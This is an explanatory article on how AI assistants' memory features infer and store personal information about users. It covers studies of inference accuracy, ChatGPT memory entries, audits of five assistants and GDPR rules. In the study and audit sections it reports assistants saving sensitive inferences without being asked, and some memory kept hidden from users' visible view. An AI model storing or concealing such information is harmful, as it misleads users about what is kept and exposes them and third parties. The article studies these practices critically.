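Many of the errors could be fixed. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments, then had the first model revise the attributes the classifier flagged. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. In testing, the classifier caught about 93% of the problematic attributes, but about 40% of the attributes it flagged were acceptable. Those false alarms could be tolerable in a memory system if a flag only led to more cautious wording.

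The entailment test is stricter than some measures of accuracy. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts the claims models make about users into grounded, reasonable, stereotyped and fabricated, and counts only the last two as over-inference. A judge could call "Is vegetarian" reasonable, and a profile containing only reasonable guesses would have an over-inference rate of zero. This rate is a sensible measure of whether a model invents things, but it doesn't show users which entries they supplied themselves.

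### Why confident guesses about rare traits fail

A confidence score is useful only if it accounts for how common the trait is. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users have a medical condition, and that a cue, such as mentioning a fever that won't go away, appears in the chats of 80% of the people who have it and 10% of everyone else. Only about 14% of the users who show the cue would have the condition, even though the cue is eight times as common among people who have it.

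Among 1,000 users, 20 have the condition, and 16 of them show the cue. Of the other 980, 98 show it too. So the cue picks out 114 people, of whom only 16 have the condition. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the same result:

```
P(condition | cue) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10)
                   = 0.016 / 0.114
                   ≈ 0.14
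```

The cue raises the probability from 2% to about 14%. If a system wrote "Has the condition" for everyone who showed the cue, it would be wrong about six times out of seven. If half of all users had the condition, the same cue would raise the probability to 89%. This is one reason a model can guess common traits well and rare ones badly from equally strong evidence. Many diagnoses are rare, and a wrong entry about one can do particular harm.

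More evidence helps, but only if it is independent. A second cue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 57%, and a third to 91%. But cues from one person's life tend to share a cause. The long fever, the sick note and the absence on Friday may all come from one infection, and a system that counts them as three separate signs will greatly overestimate the probability.

A model might allow for how rare a condition is when it chooses its confidence score, but GUM does not guarantee this, because the score is only a number that the model writes when prompted. To check the scores, Shaikh and colleagues built a GUM for each of 18 people from 200 of that person's emails. The participants rated 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence.

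The researchers call GUM's confidence scores well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the propositions are right. They cite a Brier score of 0.17, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct proposition as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Without the Retrieve step the score was 0.36, so comparing new propositions with relevant old ones clearly helped. But a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, almost as good as GUM.

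In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. Of the propositions they reviewed, they rated 79% accurate, but the system's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 it would have achieved by giving every proposition 79% confidence. Shaikh and colleagues found that the errors came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. But many of the propositions were commonplace, such as that someone traveled often or worked at a particular company, so good results on them don't show that the system could judge whether someone has a rare illness.

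### How well models infer personal attributes

Research on language models' ability to infer personal details from text largely goes back to *Beyond Memorization*, by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023). They collected 520 public Reddit profiles and labeled eight attributes by hand, including age, sex, location and income. Nine models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone. The best, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. In the researchers' best-known example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute, and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

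"Inference" has a broader meaning in this experiment than in the entailment test because it includes attributes that the writer states outright. About a quarter of the labels were at the easiest level, where comments tended to state the attribute directly. Human readers labeled an attribute only when they found enough evidence for it, so the 85.5% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would be right about a random person. The labels were also the researchers' own judgments, which the commenters had not confirmed.

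In the experiment, Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed every place name it could find. The tool helped most at the easiest level, where accuracy fell by 41 percentage points, and least at the hardest, where it fell by 8. So a filter that only looks for explicit personal details would miss many of the clues a model can use.

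Despite these results, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that only 5.8% of the published privacy research they surveyed addressed this kind of indirect inference. Later experiments more closely resemble the conversations people have with assistants. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about their mental health. They instructed Claude to treat personal information as private and to deflect sensitive questions. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile, then tried to infer 21 attributes from the transcript.

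The model guessed nine attributes per conversation on average. Its first guess was correct 76.5% of the time, and one of its top three was correct 94.3% of the time. Its first guesses recovered seven of the profile's 21 attributes, or about a third. The top-three figure overstates the model's accuracy on some attributes. For example, one scale of psychological distress has only three levels, so three different guesses always include the right one.

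The accuracy of first guesses varied by attribute in a similar way in both experiments:

| Attribute | GPT-4 on Reddit comments (2023) | GPT-5.4 on simulated mental-health chats (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 100% |
| Marital status | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Age | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 64.8% |
| Education | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| Income | 62.5% | 37.5% (only 8 guesses) |

The columns don't measure progress between the two models, because the texts and the answer options differed. Both models did best on attributes that people reveal with a phrase such as "my husband", and worse on those that require more interpretation. For past or present mental health conditions, GPT-5.4 was right 94.9% of the time. That figure calls for caution, because the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of people with low, moderate and serious distress, and every conversation was about mental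 health. Such conditions would be rarer in ordinary chats, so a model would raise more false alarms there.

The simulation also affected which attributes could be inferred. Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared their simulated chats with transcripts of real counseling sessions and found about nine attributes per conversation in both. But the severity of depression came up in 86% of the simulated chats and only 27% of the real sessions, while evidence of the person's sex appeared in 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real sessions. The researchers conclude that their method probably overstates how often mental health details are exposed and understates how often demographic ones are.

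How much a model can infer about a user depends heavily on the data it receives. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used artificial profiles to test six models that accept both images and text. The average score for inferring sex was 18.5 out of 100 from text alone and 92.9 with images. GPT-4 did far better from text in 2023, but only on profiles in which a person had already found evidence. As users share more photos and screenshots with assistants, results from text alone will increasingly understate what assistants can infer.

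Personality seems harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' guesses with people's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. The correlations were close to zero, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best model reached 0.05 on whether a person is reserved and 0.17 on whether they tend to find fault with others. An inferred entry such as "Is reserved" may therefore be little better than a random guess, even if "Lives in Melbourne", inferred by the same model, deserves some trust. A developer would find it hard to justify a single confidence threshold for the whole profile without checking it separately for each kind of trait.

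### How a guess can become a recorded fact

In these experiments, a model guesses from existing text. An assistant can also act on its guess, and the user's response can then make the guess look like something the user said. If the user answers the lentil curry suggestion with "Thanks, that looks good", a summary of the chat may record that they are vegetarian, though the reply doesn't establish that.

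Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this loop with 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes from US census records. Each user talked with an assistant over 80 sessions. The software stored summaries of earlier sessions in both versions of the experiment, but the assistant could consult them in only one. By the later sessions, the records from the version with memory revealed a larger number of correct attributes for all four models tested.

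The difference came from what the assistant said. With memory, 38% of its responses mentioned or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier session. Users confirmed these details or, more often, left them unchallenged. The summaries recorded some of the details that the assistant had introduced and the user hadn't corrected, even though the summarizing model had instructions to record only what the user said. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, users later disclosed it less often, and the drop was about twice what the effect on single replies would predict.

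Users had no good way to respond to a wrong guess, because correcting it means revealing the truth and leaving it alone can make the error permanent in the record. Declining to discuss the subject didn't solve the problem either. When users were instructed not to state their attributes, they refused more often if the truth was sensitive, such as not having health insurance. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted towards the sensitive answer, so it was more often right about people who lacked insurance and more often wrong about people who had it.

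Most of this evidence comes from one model playing the users, and a real person might object more often or give up on the assistant. In a pilot with eight people, though, every participant had more attributes newly inferred when memory was on, despite instructions not to state any. Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced exposure to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the answers.

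### What people think of inferences about themselves

In Monteiro and colleagues' study of 18 ChatGPT users, each participant explored the Reflective Layer's results for about 15 minutes and chose one inference that stood out in each of the six categories. The software then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences (one was missing) on five-point scales, then discussed them in interviews.

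Participants rated 77% of these inferences as accurate and were neutral about another 7%. These rates may not hold for everything the tool produced, because participants were asked to rate only about 3% of the 7,395 inferences, and neither half of the selection was random. People may also accept a vague or flattering description of their personality more readily than a wrong job title.

Participants were mostly comfortable with the system making the inferences, rating their comfort at about 4 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had the lowest ratings, averaging 1.74. Those that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, though there were only 12. Surprise seems to matter because it changes what people object to. One participant, shown an inference that they might be socially isolated, didn't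 dispute it but hadn't expected the system to be able to work it out from their chats.

Participants didn't always want the system to know things it had inferred correctly. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, they saw little use in the system knowing 23. Some participants thought of ChatGPT as a work tool and saw no reason for it to keep track of their family. Others objected to accurate inferences about their gender identity or unpublished research. In all, 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones made participants uncomfortable. Better models might reduce the number of uncomfortable inferences that are inaccurate but could increase the number that are accurate.

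The study's participants rated how comfortable they were with the AI company using an inference to improve future conversations, advertisers using it to choose ads, and outside tools using it to act on the user's behalf, for instance by drafting an email or booking an appointment. They were least comfortable with inferences about relationships and most comfortable with those about interests.

| Average comfort, out of 5 | AI company | Advertisers | Tools acting for the user |
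|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show which mattered more. About half the participants also found the idea of an outside tool acting for the user too abstract, so the results in the last column may change as people gain experience with such tools.

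The sample is also a reason for caution. It had 18 people in the United States, most of whom used AI daily, so it can't represent everyone who uses an assistant. People willing to upload a chat history for a study may also worry less than average about privacy. However, nine participants reported high concern about privacy, and even they gave the AI company an average rating of 3.56. Each person gave about 12 of the 215 ratings, so the ratings carry less information than they would if each came from a different person.

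The most important limit is that the inferences came from a research tool rather than ChatGPT's own profile. Monteiro and colleagues say their study can't determine whether a commercial assistant would form or keep the same inferences. The tool also showed participants the messages behind each inference, which may have made the inferences easier to accept. ChatGPT's saved memories and summaries don't show those messages. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people react to inferences they can inspect than of how they would react to a profile they had never seen.

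Interview participants didn't regard every request they typed as permission to draw lasting conclusions from it. They were generally more willing to accept conclusions drawn from what they had said to describe themselves than from text they had supplied to get a task done. One had brainstormed about acting for a business course and found that the tool had recorded an interest in acting. Several wanted the tool to discard information from a single task when that task ended.

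## What studies of real profiles have found

To learn what ChatGPT has stored about people, researchers need those people to share their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT users can give that copy to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported study of ChatGPT's memory, used data donated this way. It found that 96% of entries appeared without a request from the user, the figure quoted earlier.

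### Where the 2,050 entries came from

Dash and colleagues analyzed 80 of the 300 ChatGPT users whom Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. All 300 joined through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and their data was collected between July 2025 and January 2026. Everyone had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the results describe heavy users. Nearly three quarters of the 80 were men, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States.

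In the donated files, ChatGPT's memory tool appears under the name "bio". The researchers searched for every change this tool had confirmed and traced each one back to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each. This total counts each time the tool wrote to memory, so a participant's profile on any given day may have been shorter, because ChatGPT or the user could have replaced or deleted entries.

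### How many entries users asked for

To find requests, Dash and colleagues used software to search the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". The software found such terms before 84 entries, or 4%, and 25 people had made at least one such request.

Keyword matching can miss requests, such as "From now on, keep your answers short," which contains none of the listed words. It can also flag sentences that request nothing, such as "I can't remember what that store was called," which contains two of them. The terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

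Two analyses of another set of donated histories differ on how often users ask for something to be remembered. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found that 4.6% of memory updates came from requests. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, had a language model label the entries and found signs of a request in 0.6%. Both analyses appear to cover the same 766 people, so the difference probably comes from the methods.

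Explicit commands were rare by every count, but none of the counts measures how many entries users would have refused. In an example from Dash and colleagues' paper, someone typed "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved it. A person who writes that may well expect ChatGPT to take it into account later, or may only be making conversation.

### Personal data and health information

Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each entry against definitions from the GDPR. The model found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data, which the GDPR protects most strictly, in 7%. Special-category data include health, religion and sexual orientation. More than half of the participants (54%) had at least one entry containing such data, and 35% had health information stored, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember such details unless the user asked.

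The labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers labeled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. Because both labels are uncommon, a program that never applied either one could score higher than that. If the true shares were 28% and 7%, it would be right 72% of the time on the first label and 93% on the second, an average of more than 80%. The 7% is also only about 140 entries, so a few dozen mistakes would change it considerably.

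Even with perfect labeling, 28% would probably be too low under the law's definition of personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A ChatGPT profile belongs to someone's account, so even "prefers short answers" relates to an identifiable person, and nearly every entry about a user would count. GPT-4o's instructions were narrower, with names, addresses and phone numbers as examples of personal data and a language preference as an example of non-personal information. The 28% is therefore closer to the share of entries whose wording helps to identify someone.

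*Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) contains a different mistake. It gives 28% as the share of entries with information that the GDPR classifies as sensitive, but the correct share was 7%.

### Wishes, feelings and beliefs

Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label entries for seven kinds of mental state, taken from psychological research on how people understand other minds. The model labeled 52% of entries with at least one. Its labels agreed with the researchers' 93% of the time, so this figure is more reliable than the ones for personal data.

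Some of these entries are intimate. One records a fear of failure over major career decisions, and another that the user sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family. But 73% of the entries with a mental state contained a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences, such as wanting short answers. Emotions appeared in 14% of the entries with a mental state, or about 7% of all entries. The headline of Harrison Dupré (2026), *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users*, suggests something more clinical than a list of mostly goals and preferences.

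Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favored lasting goals and motives over passing moods. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of keeping information that will be useful later. It also means a profile could reveal a lot about what someone wants from life without containing anything the GDPR specially protects.

### Whether the entries match what users said

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate how well the user's messages supported each entry, from 5 (directly stated) to 1 (unsupported or contradicted). The shares below come from comparing entries with the user's full history, while the examples come from a stricter comparison with only the message that triggered the entry.

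| Rating | Share of entries | User's message | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asks for help with questions to put to an employer at an interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Asks what Schopenhauer meant by a sentence | The user is exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana" |
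| Unsupported | 4% | Asks for a cover letter and attaches a file | The user's name |

The Nirvana entry is a plausible guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. The three lower ratings together cover 23% of entries, about seven per person.

Not all of those were errors. The judge had no access to uploaded files, so it marked the name in the last row as unsupported even though ChatGPT may have taken it from the attachment. The Schopenhauer entry is arguably observed information, since it mostly just records the question. A rating of 5 also doesn't mean that an entry is true. The judge only compared texts, so a faithful summary of a role-play or a pasted document would score well too.

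The study's abstract gives a more favorable figure, that 84% of entries are "directly grounded in user context". The 84% is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history. This word overlap is a poor test of whether the user said something. If the user had only mentioned Nirvana, "User likes Nirvana" could score 100%, because "user" and "likes" very likely appeared elsewhere in the comparison text, which included ChatGPT's own earlier entries about the same person.

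When the researchers compared entries with the triggering message alone, average overlap was 47%. It rose to 63% with the user's earlier messages from the same conversation and to 70% with earlier entries from that conversation. Some of the rise reflects real support from the user's earlier statements, but longer text also contains more words that can match by chance. The judge's ratings have a milder form of the same problem because the judge could also treat earlier entries as evidence. An earlier wrong guess could then support a similar later one, much as guesses became records in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations. The 77% is still the better figure to quote because the judge considered what the sentences meant.

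### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that checks messages before they reach ChatGPT. It predicts the entry ChatGPT might write, warns the user if that entry would be sensitive, and suggests a more general wording for the message. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

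The researchers adapted three openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, both by training them further on about 87 examples from five participants and, separately, by putting ten examples in the prompt. Human reviewers rated the best model's predicted entries as highly similar to the real ones in about 78% of cases after training and 84% with examples in the prompt.

The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had led to entries. They asked GPT-4o which version of each message attributed less to the user personally, and it chose the rewritten one 94% of the time for the trained model and every time for the prompted one. Reviewers judged that the answers remained useful in 87% of cases for the trained model and 91% for the prompted one.

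The test shows that the tool removes "I" from a question, usually without making the answer worse. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would then store less, because the researchers never sent the rewritten messages to an account with memory on and checked its profile. ChatGPT might not store less, since the request for bands like Nirvana didn't mention the user's tastes and it still drew a conclusion about them. It could similarly record that someone who asks about quitting cannabis wants to quit.

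Rewriting a message can also remove the details needed to answer it. One message in the study came from a woman who gave her age, weight, symptoms and a blood test result, and asked whether she might have diabetes. One suggested rewrite kept the question but replaced the details with a mention of "personal data and symptoms", which left too little information for a doctor or a chatbot to give a useful answer.

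### A larger sample and other people's information

Garimella analyzed 12,112 entries from 766 people in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere who had donated their histories. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, labeled each entry for personal data, sensitive topics, information about other people and several other features. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10. Garimella checked some of the labels by hand and describes the results as a first pass that may contain errors.

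About 65% of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries, close to the roughly 11% implied by Dash and colleagues' figures. Only 84 entries, or 0.7%, were highly sensitive, but they belonged to 46 people, about one user in 17. One of these entries listed six drugs, most with doses. Another contained a working database username and password that a student had typed while asking for homework help.

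Garimella also counted the entries that identify other people, which Dash and colleagues did not do. There were 703, or 5.8% of the total, in the profiles of more than a quarter of the users. They included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and coworkers' opinions of the user. These people are in the same position as the manager in the fever message.

Entries that are harmless on their own may also identify a person when combined, such as a home city, an employer and a spouse's first name. GPT-5 rated the risk of re-identification as medium for 83% of the 577 users with at least three entries, and as high for 2.3%. Nobody tested these ratings by trying to identify the users.

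GPT-5 also labeled each entry as stated or inferred, but Garimella's post gives no results for these labels, so the larger sample has no figure to compare with Dash and colleagues' 77%.

Zaman and Hoque studied health information in what seems to be the same collection. They grouped entries by conversation, which may explain why they had 7,051 items and Garimella had 12,112. They report health disclosures in 41% of their items, but the same model gave 82% of the items the lowest risk score, which they had defined as containing no personal health data. Going by those scores, at most 18% of the items contained any. Most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age, sex or occupation.

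Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. They give an example, with details altered for privacy, of an entry about a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings, which would soon be out of date. Their counts don't show that such entries were typical, however. ChatGPT seems to have kept symptoms less readily than other health details, since symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in the chats but only 4% in memory. The share of high-risk items was 3.6% in both.

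### What is known about profiles since June 2026

All three analyses cover saved memories from before OpenAI's June 2026 redesign. Dash and colleagues' data end in January 2026, and Zaman and Hoque's in February. Even then, these memories may have been only part of what ChatGPT could use, because OpenAI was already running the first version of dreaming alongside them.

Press reports in October 2026 often presented the results as current, as Harrison Dupré's present-tense headline did. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) has a similar headline but warns that the figures describe one dataset and that word overlap doesn't prove an entry accurate. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, stated that OpenAI had changed the system after the study.

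Repeating the study on the new system may be difficult. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they could tell in September 2026, the file users download from ChatGPT no longer contains memory entries. Without them, researchers can't use donated data to compare entries with messages.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is the closest thing to an audit of the newer systems. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026, using two fictional users with about 83 personal attributes each. The users had unusual details so that an assistant couldn't guess them. Software held ordinary conversations in which the fictional users revealed these attributes without asking the assistant to remember anything.

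Afterwards the researchers deleted the chats but kept the stored memory. To look for the attributes, they read any memory the product displayed, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and asked it about each attribute by name.

| Assistant | Attributes in visible memory | Attributes given in reply to a general question | Attributes given in reply to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
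| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Copilot | None | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | None | 17% | 30% |

On average, visible memory contained 21 percentage points fewer attributes than specific questions recovered, but the gap varied widely between assistants. Claude had no gap, while ChatGPT's visible memory held little more than half of what it could repeat when asked. A ChatGPT user who checked only visible memory would have missed much of their profile. Gemini's result may be out of date because Google released its Memory summary after the test.

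Few people reveal 83 attributes, including a social security number, in about a dozen conversations, so the percentages are not estimates for real users. Some of the hidden information may also have come from deleted chats that the assistant could still access, rather than from a profile. It is unclear which ChatGPT system the researchers tested, because they used free accounts and the new dreaming went to paying subscribers first.

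The method also can't measure how much an assistant infers. Jarin and colleagues knew what their fictional users had said, so they could check whether an assistant had kept it, but they had no list of the conclusions it might have added. No published audit appears to have measured how much of a profile written by background synthesis is inferred.

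## What the law requires before a profile is kept

The GDPR lets companies store or use personal data only for one of six listed reasons, called legal bases. It covers any assistant offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. By contrast, California's privacy law generally lets a business collect personal information once it has given notice. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided which legal basis an assistant's memory needs. The rulings below come from disputes about social networks, pharmacies and public officials, so applying them to memory involves some guesswork.

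Companies can carry out their legal duties more easily for a profile than for a trained model. Loomba and Leong point out that saved information is usually kept in storage that the company can search, much like a customer database. A company can therefore hardly argue that it cannot find an entry.

The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so a user who complains to an assistant about their manager doesn't break it. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant. If the company stores "Manager took an absence badly last year", it is processing the manager's personal data as well as the user's, and it needs a legal basis for both.

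### When memory becomes profiling

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, performance at work, interests or behavior. Storing "Has had a fever for three weeks" is not an evaluation, but concluding that the user has a chronic illness or fears for their job is. A system that writes inferences about people is therefore profiling them, while one that keeps only stated information may avoid profiling when it writes an entry.

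Profiling is legal, but the company has to tell people about it and, if it relies on legitimate interests, let them object. Much stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Suggesting a recipe falls far below that threshold, but rejecting a job applicant because of remembered remarks about sick leave could well reach it.

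### Contract, legitimate interests and consent

The Court of Justice of the EU stressed in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, C-184/20) that the list of legal bases is exhaustive. Three of the six bases could plausibly support memory in a consumer product. The other three cover legal obligations, threats to life and public tasks.

Under the contract basis, a company may process the data it needs to carry out its agreement with the user. The Court reads "needs" strictly. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (FRA, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023), one question was whether personalized content was necessary to provide a social network. According to Matheson's *CJEU ruling on the intersection of data protection and competition law*, the Court accepted that personalization was useful but not "objectively indispensable", because Meta could offer the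 network without it.

The same difficulty applies to general assistants, because ChatGPT and Claude both work with memory off. The contract basis is easier to justify for a companion app sold on the promise of remembering its users, or for any assistant that saves an item because the user said "remember this". It can't cover the manager, who has no contract with the company.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, though it can be commercial; the processing must be necessary for that interest; and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh the company's. Sparing users from repeating themselves easily passes the first test. The second is harder to pass because a less intrusive design, such as memory confined to one project, might work nearly as well.

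The third test depends partly on what people reasonably expect. Someone who knows an assistant has a memory may expect it to keep their preferred programming language, but probably not an estimate of how much they worry about being fired. Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT keeps some information hidden from users, which weakens the company's case further because users can't form expectations about a record they can't see. Legitimate interests still look like the most workable basis for memory that is on by default, provided the entries are ordinary and users have a real chance to object.

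Consent is the only one of the three that leaves the decision to the user, and a default setting doesn't count as consent. The GDPR requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made through a statement or a clear action. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court held that users of a lottery website didn't consent to cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, and leaving a memory setting on is the same kind of inaction.

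Each condition has consequences for memory:

- "Freely given" means that the user can refuse memory and still use the parts of the service that don't depend on it.
- "Specific" means that agreeing to remembered preferences doesn't also cover using them to train a model.
- "Informed" means that the user knows who will use the information and for what.
- The company must be able to prove that the user agreed, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was.

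A user can give valid consent in advance, without being asked before every entry, by agreeing to a described purpose and described kinds of information. The description has to let a user who mentions a fever foresee that the profile might include an illness, and a promise to "personalize your experience" wouldn't do that.

### Rules that apply to every entry

Even with a legal basis, a company must follow the GDPR's general principles, and automatic memory strains several of them.

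Purpose limitation requires a company to state a specific purpose when it collects information and bars later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. In a 2013 opinion, a working party of the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of wording that is usually too vague. If a user mentions a fever to get a note written, using that information months later to shape a job application needs a separate justification. Because health information is sensitive, it is harder to argue that the two uses are compatible.

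Under data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court thought that a general reference to "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" would have served the purpose. By analogy, an assistant that drafts sick notes might need to record "Prefers brief absence notes", but not details about the user's fever, their manager or last year's trouble.

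Memory also tends to accumulate. In a 2024 case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the Court held that a social network may not combine and analyze all the data it has about a person for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The judgment doesn't mention assistants, but a background process that rereads years of conversations is open to the same objection, and the chance that the data may be useful one day is a weak justification.

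Accuracy covers wrong guesses as well as outdated facts. Loomba and Leong treat their example of the mistaken entry about a gluten allergy as an accuracy problem under Article 5 of the GDPR. A company has to take reasonable steps to correct or erase such errors. This is easier if it records "Asked for a vegetarian dinner on 3 June" instead of "Is vegetarian", because the dated request stays true whatever the user eats next.

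Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep an entry in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. An entry such as "Will miss work on Friday" serves no obvious purpose by the following week. GUM shows that expiry dates are technically feasible, but Mem0 leaves them to the developer, who will often be responsible for complying with the GDPR.

Article 25 applies these limits to default settings. Unless the user chooses otherwise, a product should process only the personal data that each purpose requires. This rule covers both the amount of data and how long the company keeps it. One could argue that memory should therefore be off by default, or start with a narrow scope, but no authority appears to have ruled on either argument.

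### Inferences as special-category data

An inference about an identifiable person can be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data because they expressed an opinion about the candidate. An AI assistant makes a similar assessment when it infers that a user "has a chronic illness".

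Article 9 also prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. Most of the exceptions are for bodies such as hospitals, employers, charities and courts. Another covers information that a person has clearly made public, but sharing something in a private chat doesn't make it public. Contractual necessity and legitimate interest are not exceptions, so a company that runs a consumer assistant usually needs explicit consent.

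C-184/20 extended this protection to traits that can be inferred from the data. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but someone who reads it beside the official's name can often deduce the official's sexual orientation. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" beliefs or ethnic origin but "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court held that this difference in wording doesn't mean health data need a more direct link. It noted that the GDPR defines health data as data that reveal a person's health status, and reasoned that a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection Article 9 is meant to provide.

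The ruling formally covers publication on a website that anyone can read, and a ChatGPT profile is private. Later cases applied similar reasoning to private businesses. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* describes one about pharmacy products ordered online. The Court treated the order details as health data, even for medicines that need no prescription. It required only a certain degree of probability that the customer was the patient. It also confirmed that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, so a false profile entry such as "Has a chronic illness" has the same protection as a true one.

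*A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, asks where the reasoning of C-184/20 would stop. Language models make that question more pressing. Staab and colleagues showed how much a model can deduce from ordinary comments, so almost any long chat history might indirectly reveal a protected trait to a capable enough reader. One sensible limit would be to apply Article 9 only when a system draws or records the sensitive conclusion, not whenever the text would support it. The Court hasn't adopted that limit, and it has said that the prohibition applies whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information, which makes the limit harder to defend.

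### The fever and the vegetarian dinner

A profile entry such as "Has had a fever for three weeks" is health data, so the company usually needs the user's explicit consent to keep it. A user who mentioned the fever only to ask for a sick note probably hasn't given that consent, because they said nothing about storage. "Remember that I've had a fever" comes closer because the user expressly asks for the fact to be stored, but they would also need to understand what the company might do with it. No authority seems to have ruled on whether such a command can amount to explicit consent.

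Vaguer wording helps only if it removes the health information, as "Likes short messages to colleagues" does. "Often needs sick notes" still reveals something about the user's health.

A request for a vegetarian dinner is harder to classify. Article 9 doesn't mention diet, so it covers a request like this only if it reveals a religion, a philosophical belief or a health condition. People also order vegetarian meals for the price, the taste or the climate, or because a guest is coming. The note "Asked for a vegetarian dinner" is therefore very likely ordinary personal data.

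It is more doubtful that "Is vegetarian" reveals a religious or philosophical belief. Under equality law, one British employment tribunal found in 2019 that a claimant's vegetarianism was not a protected philosophical belief, and another found in 2020 that a claimant's ethical veganism was. Neither decision binds a data protection authority, but both depended on the conviction behind the diet, which an assistant seldom knows. "Eats only halal food" would be a much clearer case, as would "Is vegetarian" beside an entry about fasting on particular holy days, since the two together suggest a religion.

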